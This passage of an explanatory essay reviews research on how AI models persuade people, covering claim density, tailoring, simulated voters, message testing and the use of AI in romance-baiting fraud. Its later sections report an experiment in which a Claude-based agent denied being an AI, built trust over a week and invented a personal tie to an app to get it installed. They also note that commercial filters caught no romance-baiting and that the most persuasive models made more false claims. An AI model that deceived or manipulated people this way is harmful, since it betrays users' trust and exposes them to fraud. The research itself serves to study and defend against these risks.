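An AI model with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the most persuasive versions were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a persuader who combined the best model, training and instructions would achieve an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. Such an AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

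This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, versions that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than versions that made the same total number of claims but fewer false ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and moves on to weaker material.

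People seem to be poor at noticing when a persuader makes inaccurate claims. In the contests against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The question covered the whole conversation, so some people may have caught a particular error without mentioning it. Even so, getting things wrong apparently does a persuader little harm during the conversation.

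### What happened when the AI slowed down

Claim density could also explain why the AI lost its lead over expert debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. This left it level with the debaters who had practised against it (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead).

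Participants' ratings fit the explanation. They rated the slower AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 conditions, which used different groups of human persuaders and different versions of the AI. The average number of claims in each condition accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the study didn't randomly assign how many claims persuaders made. The debaters made more claims than ordinary people, but they also had years of practice at putting a case together. The models differ in style as well as in how many facts they produce. Persuasion might also partly explain the number of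 claims, because people who are warming to an argument may keep talking and so hear more of it.

The slowed-down AI is better evidence, because the software assigned people to it at random. But the restriction changed message length, waiting time and the number of claims at once. The randomly assigned instructions in the Science experiments have the same problem, since telling a model to use facts may also make it sound more confident or write more. It helps that Hackenburg and colleagues found, in their statistical analysis, that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varies only the number of claims and keeps length and speed the same.

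The debaters' own results are a reason for caution. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, but were barely more or less persuasive. Those figures imply that they still made fewer than five claims, while the slowed-down AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Good debaters apparently persuade more with each claim. Extra claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2.

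If the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues see several possible reasons and cannot choose between them. Each claim may make the case slightly more persuasive. Or most claims may have no effect, but making more of them raises the chance that one will convince the particular listener. Or people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

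If persuasion depends on finding the right argument for each person, a persuader who knew the target well enough could make one tailored claim instead of thirty. If people respond only to the number of arguments, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut, which is closer to manipulation than to giving reasons, even when every claim is true.

### Messages tailored to the person

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies, with 1,788 participants in total, of messages that ChatGPT and an earlier model tailored to people's personalities, moral values or political views. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one written for outgoing people and one for quiet people. Outgoing people tended to prefer the one written for them. Matching also worked for openness to experience and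 conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A repeat with 471 people gave smaller effects. Telling some of them that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities made no clear difference.

These results don't show that tailored advertisements change votes. Participants judged which advertisement was more effective, though later studies in the series also measured attitudes and intentions. The iPhone studies compared each tailored advertisement with one written for the opposite personality. Extraverts might prefer their version because they dislike an advertisement that praises quiet evenings at home, so the comparison doesn't show that their version would beat a good advertisement written for everyone.

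*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in 600 short, live online debates. Each of the 900 participants defended an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent without it of moving the participant towards its side (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64% of the time. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

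That comparison changes two things at once, because an AI replaces a person and also receives personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with the data, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that this came from a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still large, with odds 49% higher, but the confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. They say the comparison can't establish a benefit from tailoring, and they recommend caution about crediting tailoring for GPT-4's success.

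Other researchers have compared tailored and untailored messages from the same model and mostly found little difference in how well they persuade. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages with and without facts about the reader. Both kinds persuaded people, but the tailored ones did no better, even when GPT-4 had more facts about the reader.

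Sharing the reader's political identity didn't help much either. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to write as a Democrat or a Republican and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans. When the writer's apparent party matched the reader's, messages arguing for a position were about 1.2 points more persuasive than plain ones, and messages arguing against a position were about 1.3 points less persuasive. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Among the exceptions, messages claiming that American elections are rigged were 4.3 points more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in the other party's.

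In the Science experiments, where the sample was large enough to detect very small effects, personal information added 0.4 points to an effect of about 8.5. None of the three ways the researchers tried using it, including training a model on it, added more than a point. Depending on the method, the AI knew the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender, education, party and other details. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports the same pattern in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. Tailoring looked like the most effective strategy when Lin and colleagues reviewed their conversations, but they found no significant difference in a later experiment with an untailored comparison group.

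How persuasive tailored AI looks therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with. It looks powerful compared with a message for the wrong personality or an ordinary human opponent, but only slightly better, or no better, than the same AI without the personal data. In a conversation, the AI without the data can also learn about the person as they talk. If the nurse mentions that she works nights on an understaffed ward, any competent chatbot can respond to that, even if it didn't know her job beforehand. Experiments on tailored conversations therefore measure the value of knowing about someone in advance, which is less than the value of responding to them.

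Tailored messages may also rely on the wrong kind of data. Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that demographic facts are too broad to be much use and that a person's values and personality should work better, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). Two people of the same age and party may care about quite different things. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their own result doesn't rule out effective tailoring, since they tested one model and one way of instructing it. They expect future experiments to find benefits.

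GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about the groups it was writing for. In the role-playing experiment, readers correctly identified the writer's party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the model may reduce the many views within a party to a single typical one, which can read as a stereotype. A better model might be more accurate, but the most convincing arguments for a policy may be much the same for everyone, in which case no amount of personal data will help much.

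Message length could matter as well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That left too little room for much evidence, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would help explain why their estimate of the effect of tailoring, though uncertain, is so much larger than the others.

### Friendliness and familiarity

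A friendly manner can backfire. Yazan and colleagues invented a city threatened by floods, whose experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new barrier system. After reading the experts' view, 407 participants chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against it. Every version of the assistant drew on the same prepared arguments. Some versions were warm, greeting participants, praising their questions and using emojis. Some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and said so.

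The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or personal analogies alone made the assistant less persuasive, but together they made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In all four groups, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and the researchers couldn't detect any difference between the groups. Because everyone talked to an assistant, the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their decision after reading the same objections on paper.

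This warmth was also superficial. Someone who starts every reply with praise and ends it with an emoji may seem more like a salesman than a friend. An assistant that announces it will explain flood barriers in terms of your hobby may be irritating for the same reason. A romance-baiting fraudster instead asks how the victim's hospital appointment went, and takes care never to reveal the tactic.

Claude was more persuasive than the professional canvassers in the text-based charity fundraising contest, and participants rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, so some may just have been giving high marks to whoever had convinced them.

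Friendship usually takes longer than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot had access to previous conversations, and another had access to the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality. A control version had access to neither.

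People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by 0.15 points a day on a scale where the average was about 4.2. They also came to find it more competent and useful. These changes did not depend on whether the chatbot stored information about the user, even though participants clearly noticed the difference in personalisation.

Personal information had some narrower effects, which depended on where it came from. On the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot's instructions may have caused this, since the version with a memory had nothing to remember yet. Over the five days, the number of personal details people shared rose faster with that version than in the control group. People who talked to it also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task. Akbulut and colleagues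 hadn't planned these last comparisons, and they made many comparisons, so chance may account for some of the differences.

An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues describe, had similar results. Chatbots that actively sought a relationship had some effect on how attached people became to them. Remembering past conversations didn't make a chatbot more appealing, but it led people to see it more as a friend and less as a tool.

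### Voters and victims

On current evidence, a campaign would gain little by giving a chatbot voters' ages and party membership. The nurse would probably find a good general case about as convincing as one written for her. Half a point can still matter when millions of people vote, and researchers have hardly tested detailed psychological profiles in political conversations. But a campaign would gain more by choosing a persuasive model and telling it to use evidence. Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to contact, as it was in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments. Teeny made a similar point about advertising, telling Kellogg Insight that for now AI is more useful for targeting people than for personalising what they see.

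Romance-baiting is different because the fraudster has to win trust before any argument about money can work. The widower must believe that his friend exists, likes him and has done well from her investments. Facts about him help her pick a man with savings, invent a past that resembles his and remember his daughter's name. Forgetting that name would give her away, while a campaign's bot has no need to know it. We can therefore infer very little about how useful personal data is to her from the 0.4-point gain it produced in political conversations.

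The results on claims may not carry over either. People in the experiments had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, and even then, facts had less effect on petition signatures than on opinions. A cautious saver might become more suspicious if a stranger gave him a lot of figures, but might be reassured if they came from someone he had trusted for two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective.

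People seldom notice when a persuader's facts are wrong, and this finding is the most likely to apply to fraud because a fake investment comes with many false claims. The growth in closeness over five days may also apply, since it suggests that a fraudster could make some progress by writing every day, even without clever tailoring. But those participants knew they were talking to an AI, and it never asked them for money.

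## Can an AI be used to rehearse and refine persuasion?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI did the persuading, but a human persuader can also use AI to prepare. A canvasser might practise on a model that plays a doubtful voter and then gives her feedback. A campaign might write fifty versions of a message, test them all on simulated voters and send real voters the one that did best. Practice should make the persuader more skilled in any later conversation, while testing improves only the message.

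### Practising against the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI coaching could make elite debaters more persuasive. After losing to the AI, 43 of the 56 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI, see what it would have written in their place, and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, which was the first feedback the debaters had received on their persuasiveness. They then argued the same policy positions again for the same prizes.

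With coaching, the debaters wrote messages about ten words (19%) longer and made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement could be due to chance. Their effect of 9.7 points was still the largest of any human group, and the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

This doesn't prove that coaching is useless. A gain of 2.5 points would be large for people who started at about 8, and the debaters held only about five practice conversations with the AI. But the experiment had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so even the one-point gain might come from greater familiarity with the issues.

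Typing speed probably limited what the debaters could learn. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to a stronger AI has made human players better at board games. Those players can copy a machine's move exactly, but a debater who learns that the AI wins by piling up facts still has to type them. After coaching, the debaters took 110 seconds to write 59 words, about a fifth of the length of a typical AI message.

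Beginners have more room to improve. Ordinary people had an effect of 4.7 points, 3.6 points less than the debaters, and some of that gap presumably comes from skills that people can learn. Two other results suggest that the gains might be modest. Pooling the groups, the researchers estimated that individuals' true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. This suggests that talent makes little difference in a short text conversation, though the estimates for separate groups differed. Technique also made little difference. The 71% of human conversations in which persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the rest. The persuaders chose their own approach, though, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

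Other research on beginners comes from teaching and negotiation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included eight classes that used role-play. Some students defended their investment decisions to a simulated sceptical analyst, and others a business recommendation to a demanding executive. Role-play was only one of several formats in the trial, and students can learn a subject better without becoming more persuasive.

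*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) was designed to separate the value of rehearsal from the value of good advice. Participants all spent the same amount of time preparing to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. One group rehearsed with Trucey, an AI coach based on negotiation theory, another used ordinary ChatGPT, and a third read Trucey's advice in a handbook. The handbook group was essential because people are likely to feel readier for an awkward conversation after any kind of preparation.

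Feeling ready also doesn't guarantee success. *Not My Truce* (2026) examines how personality affects how useful people find AI negotiation coaching and which techniques they take from it. But a canvassing organisation would want to know whether the nurse became more likely to change her vote. Live help is also different from practice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026), an AI coach commented on players' offers in a bargaining game before the players submitted them. Someone who bargains well with that help may be no better without it.

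### How closely simulated people match real ones

A persuader can test a message on a simulated target by giving a model a description of a person, showing it the message and asking how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this for hundreds of descriptions, with and without the message, gives an estimate of the message's effect. The estimate is only useful if the model's answers resemble those of real people.

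In the best-known test, an AI interviewer conducted two-hour voice interviews with 1,052 Americans. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. The original headline figure was 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant the model matched people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that it got 85% of answers right. Simulations that used only demographic facts, such as age and race, reached about 70% on the same measure.

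Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They now report the raw share of matching answers on the General Social Survey, a widely used American questionnaire.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
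| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the model had each person's interview and survey, it came fairly close to matching their answers as consistently as they did themselves when asked again, but with only demographic facts it did barely better than giving everyone the most popular answer. Campaigns often have little more than demographic facts about the voters on their lists. They could commission interviews, but Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or more than $60,000 in all.

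Predicting differences between groups is easier. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specially built model predicted the direction of these differences correctly 84.3% of the time, and two Claude models scored 82.9% and 80.9%. Guessing would score about 50%. But a conventional statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, so most of this success doesn't require a language model. The specially built model runs on a laptop, so a small campaign could use it.

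Simulated people also tend to be too alike. When Park and colleagues used demographic facts, the simulated answers had only 70% of the spread of real ones, and using the interviews and surveys together raised this only to 87%. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found the same problem in a questionnaire on trust in health care, where simulated answers clustered around the middle. A test on such a sample could miss the few people who would love a message or be furious about it.

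Stereotyping makes the problem worse. The demographic simulations matched a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but matched the person they were supposed to represent 61% of the time. Their attitudes also followed political ideology about twice as closely as real people's do. A simulated left-wing nurse would probably hold left-wing views on everything, whereas a real one might want both more money for hospitals and less immigration. An argument that appeals to people with mixed views could therefore look weaker than it is. Adding interviews and surveys reduced these distortions but did not remove them.

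The simulations were least accurate at predicting decisions about money. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real stakes, with decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations that relied on instructions alone predicted individual choices better than assuming everyone would make the average choice, and richer background information didn't help. On average, the simulated players also made choices closer to the one that would earn them the most than real people did.

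A long personal profile doesn't guarantee good predictions of other choices either. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.4 about 127,000 characters of information on each participant in two experiments comparing opt-in and opt-out schemes. The correlation between the predictions and people's choices was about 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy.

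A campaigner couldn't easily correct such errors by intuition. In a survey for *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people guessed the results of five experiments more accurately for human participants than for simulated ones.

### Persuading a simulated target

A simulated target can also reply, so a persuader can test a whole conversation. *TRACER* (2026) describes simulated customers for marketing conversations. They nearly passed for human in Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. A simulated customer that sounds human may still be far easier or harder to persuade than a real one.

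Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, looked for this difference by tracking beliefs through a conversation. First they had GPT-5 argue with real people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. In the 84 conversations the researchers sorted by pattern, about half the people ended an average of only 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The others ended about 44 points closer, typically after a big early jump and a partial retreat that a survey taken only before and after the conversation would have missed.

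Moore and colleagues then built a simulated target with a small network of connected beliefs. Someone who thinks short videos damage attention, for example, is more likely to think social media make people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and identifies which beliefs each one bears on. A fixed mathematical rule then raises or lowers those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network. The language model writes the target's reply only after this update. For comparison, the researchers also tested plain simulated targets, where the language model itself determined how far the target's beliefs changed.

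One test showed that the plain targets were far too agreeable. Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that just repeated that the statement was true, or false, without giving reasons. On average, plain targets moved 7.6 points more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, a plain target's agreement stayed at 3 out of 100 after arguments but rose to 92 after repetition. The target with the belief network moved 6.9 points less in response to repetition than to arguments.

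Many language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. This may explain part of the result, but the plain targets also favoured certain conclusions. A target given the belief network in its instructions, but not the fixed rule, went from 1 to 93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it stayed there.

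A persuader who relied on such targets could choose badly. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading language models and the repetitive persuader by how far they moved each kind of target. The repetitive persuader ranked second of six with the plain target, first with the target that had the network in its instructions, and last with the full belief network. A campaign that refined its messages on the plain target might therefore choose slogans that sway the simulated target but annoy voters.

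The belief network isn't a proven substitute for voters either. Its conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real ones and 65 for the plain target, but another language model did the scoring. When the researchers compared the targets' beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions, the average error was 14.3 points for the belief network and 14.5 for the plain target. They call this comparison a pilot, and it covered only one statement. They didn't test whether success with simulated targets carries over to people, which matters most to a persuader, and they leave that for future research.

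### Choosing the best of many messages

A simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because campaign professionals are poor at predicting which messages will persuade. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study that asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 political messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance.

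Language models have done well at a broader version of this task. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling published results.

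Choosing between a campaign's draft messages is harder because they usually all argue for the same candidate. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, so a forecaster can score well by recognizing that one kind of treatment will have a large effect and another almost none. The published study also includes 15 megastudies, large experiments that typically compare many ways of achieving one goal, which is closer to a campaign's situation. The correlations were lower for the megastudies, and similar to those for pooled expert forecasts. Pooling improves forecasts because individual errors partly cancel out.

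The models also overestimate the size of effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with people and simulations, the typical simulated effect was about five to eight times too large. This would ruin a forecast of how many votes a message will win. It does less harm when a campaign only wants to know which message is best, because multiplying every prediction by five doesn't change their order.

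The benefit of choosing depends on how much the messages differ in effect, how accurate the predictions are and how many messages there are to choose from. Suppose the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of *s* points and a correlation of *r* with the predicted effects. If both follow a bell curve, a message whose prediction is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a true effect only *r* × *s* points above average, and the rest of its apparent advantage is error.

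The best of several predictions will usually be well above average. If *E* is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of *k* predictions exceeds the average, on average, then

expected gain = *r* × *s* × *E*.

*E* is about 1.54 for ten messages and about 2.51 for a hundred. With a spread of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of ten gains 0.5 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.8 points, compared with choosing at random. Choosing the best of a hundred gains about 1.3 points, only half a point more for ten times as many messages. Doubling the correlation or the spread would double the gain.

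A campaign that has one language model write all its drafts could have a problem with spread, since the drafts may turn out much alike. Similar drafts may also be why leading commercial models gained so little when Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose among the first model's replies. The open models' larger gain is good evidence that this kind of selection can help persuade real people, but the model doing the choosing had learned from more than 56,000 real conversations, and few campaigns have anything like that much data.

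### What campaigns gain from testing on real people

Campaigns have for years chosen messages by running experiments on real people. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that the testing company Swayable ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign advertisements or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The analysis included every experiment of this kind in Swayable's archive, so campaigns couldn't withhold unfavourable results.

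In each group of elections, the spread of the advertisements' true effects was roughly half the average effect. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 spread from 1.5 points to 1.4. The last two columns below show the selection formula's results for these spreads, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Spread, *s* (points) | Gain from best of 10 (points) | Gain from best of 100 (points) |
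|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Hewitt and colleagues also tried to predict which advertisements would work from their tone, emotion, messenger, use of facts and other features. Almost none of these features predicted success in one group of elections and also in the others. Campaigns therefore have good reason to run new tests every time and to be cautious about simulated voters. A language model is trained on past data and may give high ratings to whatever worked last time.

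Real tests have errors too, because each message is shown to a limited number of people. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure) and the messages' true effects have a spread of 1 point, a campaign would need to show each message to about 210 people to match a simulation with a correlation of 0.5. That would cost about $520 per message at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume. With the presidential spread of 0.3 points, it would take about 2,300 people and $5,800. A simulation would therefore save the most money when messages hardly differ, but that is probably also when its predictions are least reliable. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, the demographic simulation produced a clear effect even though the real effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

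Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns to estimate how many votes testing can gain, assuming that untested advertising costs $200 per vote. They found that a campaign should spend about 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative advertisements. Doing so raised the number of votes gained from 5,000 to about 6,600 with a $1 million budget, and from 25,000 to about 40,200 with a $5 million budget. Testing therefore helps rich campaigns most, because they can afford better tests and then show the winning advertisement to more people.

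The formula suggests that simulated targets could provide a similar benefit if they were accurate enough. With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of half the average effect, the best of ten advertisements would be about 39% more persuasive than an average one. Testing on people gave the $1 million campaign 32% more votes, after subtracting the cost of the tests. A campaign could also use a simulation to compare scripts before spending the $15,000 that Hewitt and colleagues assume an advertisement costs to make. But the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a campaign would have to test some messages on people to find out whether its own simulation came close to that.

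Both methods also depend on survey results holding up in a real election. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the advertisement that does best in a survey also does best on television, and that all effects shrink by the same proportion. They estimate that effects in the 2020 races below presidential level were about a hundred times smaller than in surveys. A gain of 0.4 points in a survey would then shrink to 0.004 points in the election, or four votes for every 100,000 people.

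### Who gains more

Campaigns have a strong reason to use simulated targets. Ballots are secret, so a campaign never learns which message won over a given voter, or whether any did. It could use a simulation to reduce a hundred drafts to ten, then test those on real people. Well-funded campaigns already test their messages, and simulation would improve that process. Hewitt and colleagues report that the company Swayable tested advertisements in 20 of the 36 closest races for the US House of Representatives in 2022. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025.

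A council candidate who can't afford to test her messages has more to gain from a cheap simulation than a campaign that can. But she still has to pay to reach voters, and a better leaflet wins few votes if hardly anyone reads it.

Fraudsters need simulated targets much less than political campaigns do. They contact large numbers of real people and can see who answers, who stops writing and who pays. Simulations are also likely to represent their victims worst, because a gang makes its money from a few unusual people and simulated people are too alike. The gang also needs to predict a financial decision, which the simulations in Park and colleagues' games did poorly. The fraudster writing to the widower can learn far more about him from two months of his messages than from a simulation.

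Rehearsal might be more useful to a gang late in the fraud, when a clumsy message could drive away a victim the gang has spent weeks on. It might also help new recruits, who start with less skill than the debaters. The coaching experiment provides little evidence about either case, since it tested experts who argued about public policy with strangers for 15 minutes.

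## What does AI add to fraud?

Many fraudsters already use language models to write to real victims, though they have little use for simulated ones. The best evidence comes from interviews that Gressel and colleagues held between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam compounds. Of these, 115 were low-level workers and 30 held higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and local contacts, so they may not be typical of the people still working there. However, 127 of the 145 described the same basic organisation, in which junior staff pass victims on to senior staff.

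### Contact, trust and extraction

In the first stage of romance-baiting, workers open social media and dating accounts using identities that their bosses have bought from data brokers, then send out large numbers of friendly messages. They drop anyone unpromising and move the rest to an encrypted messaging app. They say this is for privacy, but it also takes the conversation away from the original platform's fraud detection.

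In the trust stage, the worker writes as an invented person. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men wouldn't ask for details about that job, and it suggested she didn't need their money. The fraudster brings up investment gradually and doesn't need to argue for it. One victim told the researchers they had long refused to invest. The fraudster praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and suggested that the victim help manage his account instead. Later he talked about moving to the same city and building a life together.

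Extraction begins when a senior worker takes over the account and introduces a fake trading site. A copy of such a site costs a little over $200, according to one insider. The victim sees profits and can often withdraw some real money at first, which makes the site look genuine. The victim then sends larger payments, but each attempt to withdraw the money leads to a request for fees or an error message, until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

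All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work. One said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English." At least three quarters also described face-swapping video software, which lets a worker appear in a short call as the person in the photographs. One team of men who posed as soldiers kept a laptop for this purpose and used the same persona with several victims. Fewer than 35% mentioned attempts at real automation, such as bots that send greetings.

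Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour consists of conversational work that AI could readily take over. But the figure comes from one division in Myanmar, and other compounds may divide the work differently. Some of the workers it counts also open accounts and appear on video calls, which a text model can't do. The extraction stage seems least likely to be automated for now. Insiders consistently said it was too important to hand to a machine, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

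### Seven days with a human and an AI

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could manage the trust stage alone. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and 22 of the 32 who started the main study finished it. Participants thought the study was about how people form relationships online. Each spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

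One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, mostly running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that kept notes on earlier days, waited a little before replying and sometimes restarted the conversation itself. It denied being an AI when participants asked. Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks, but kept the relationship friendly rather than romantic.

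*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that participants gave the AI an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The AI's lead was clearest on questions about emotional trust and feeling connected. The gap on questions about whether the partner would keep promises was small enough that it could be due to chance.

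On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of this result depends on how many people agreed to both. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, chance would produce such a difference about 3% of the time. If even one of them did not, the probability rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

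The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked for help with a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on and had been mentioning since the fifth day. Greenberg reports that the researchers used different apps because two identical requests would have looked suspicious. But people may be more willing to try an app as a favour to a friend who worked on it than to follow a recommendation. The researchers could have tested for this by having the human and the AI swap apps for half the participants.

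The human partners the AI outperformed were beginners. Greenberg, following the researchers' description, calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, but the partners had six hours of training, less than scam compounds give new recruits. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their partners lacked the experience of real scammers, who may have been doing the job for months under threat of punishment.

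The AI may have won trust mostly by paying more attention. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to it, and several described it as a good listener. One called its company "almost addictive". A fraudster wouldn't care whether the trust came from better wording or constant availability. But compound workers with quotas to meet also write all day, so the AI might have a smaller advantage over them.

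The widower's situation differs from the participants'. Both partners in the experiment introduced themselves as members of the study team, so participants had a university's assurance that these strangers were safe. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, whereas most people who receive a stray text ignore it. And the app was free to install. Gressel and colleagues say that the 46% is not a forecast of how many people would hand over money.

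The AI kept up its human identity for a week, a finding that depends less on the comparison. Only one participant worked out the truth unaided, according to Greenberg, even though the AI once forgot a participant's name and another time introduced itself again. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting one without being told that either is an AI, and the widower has only one friend to judge.

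The models in this experiment are well over a year old, and current ones are probably better at conversation. Their developers have also added safeguards against fraud, though Gressel and colleagues tested commercial safety filters and found that they detected no romance-baiting.

### Phishing emails

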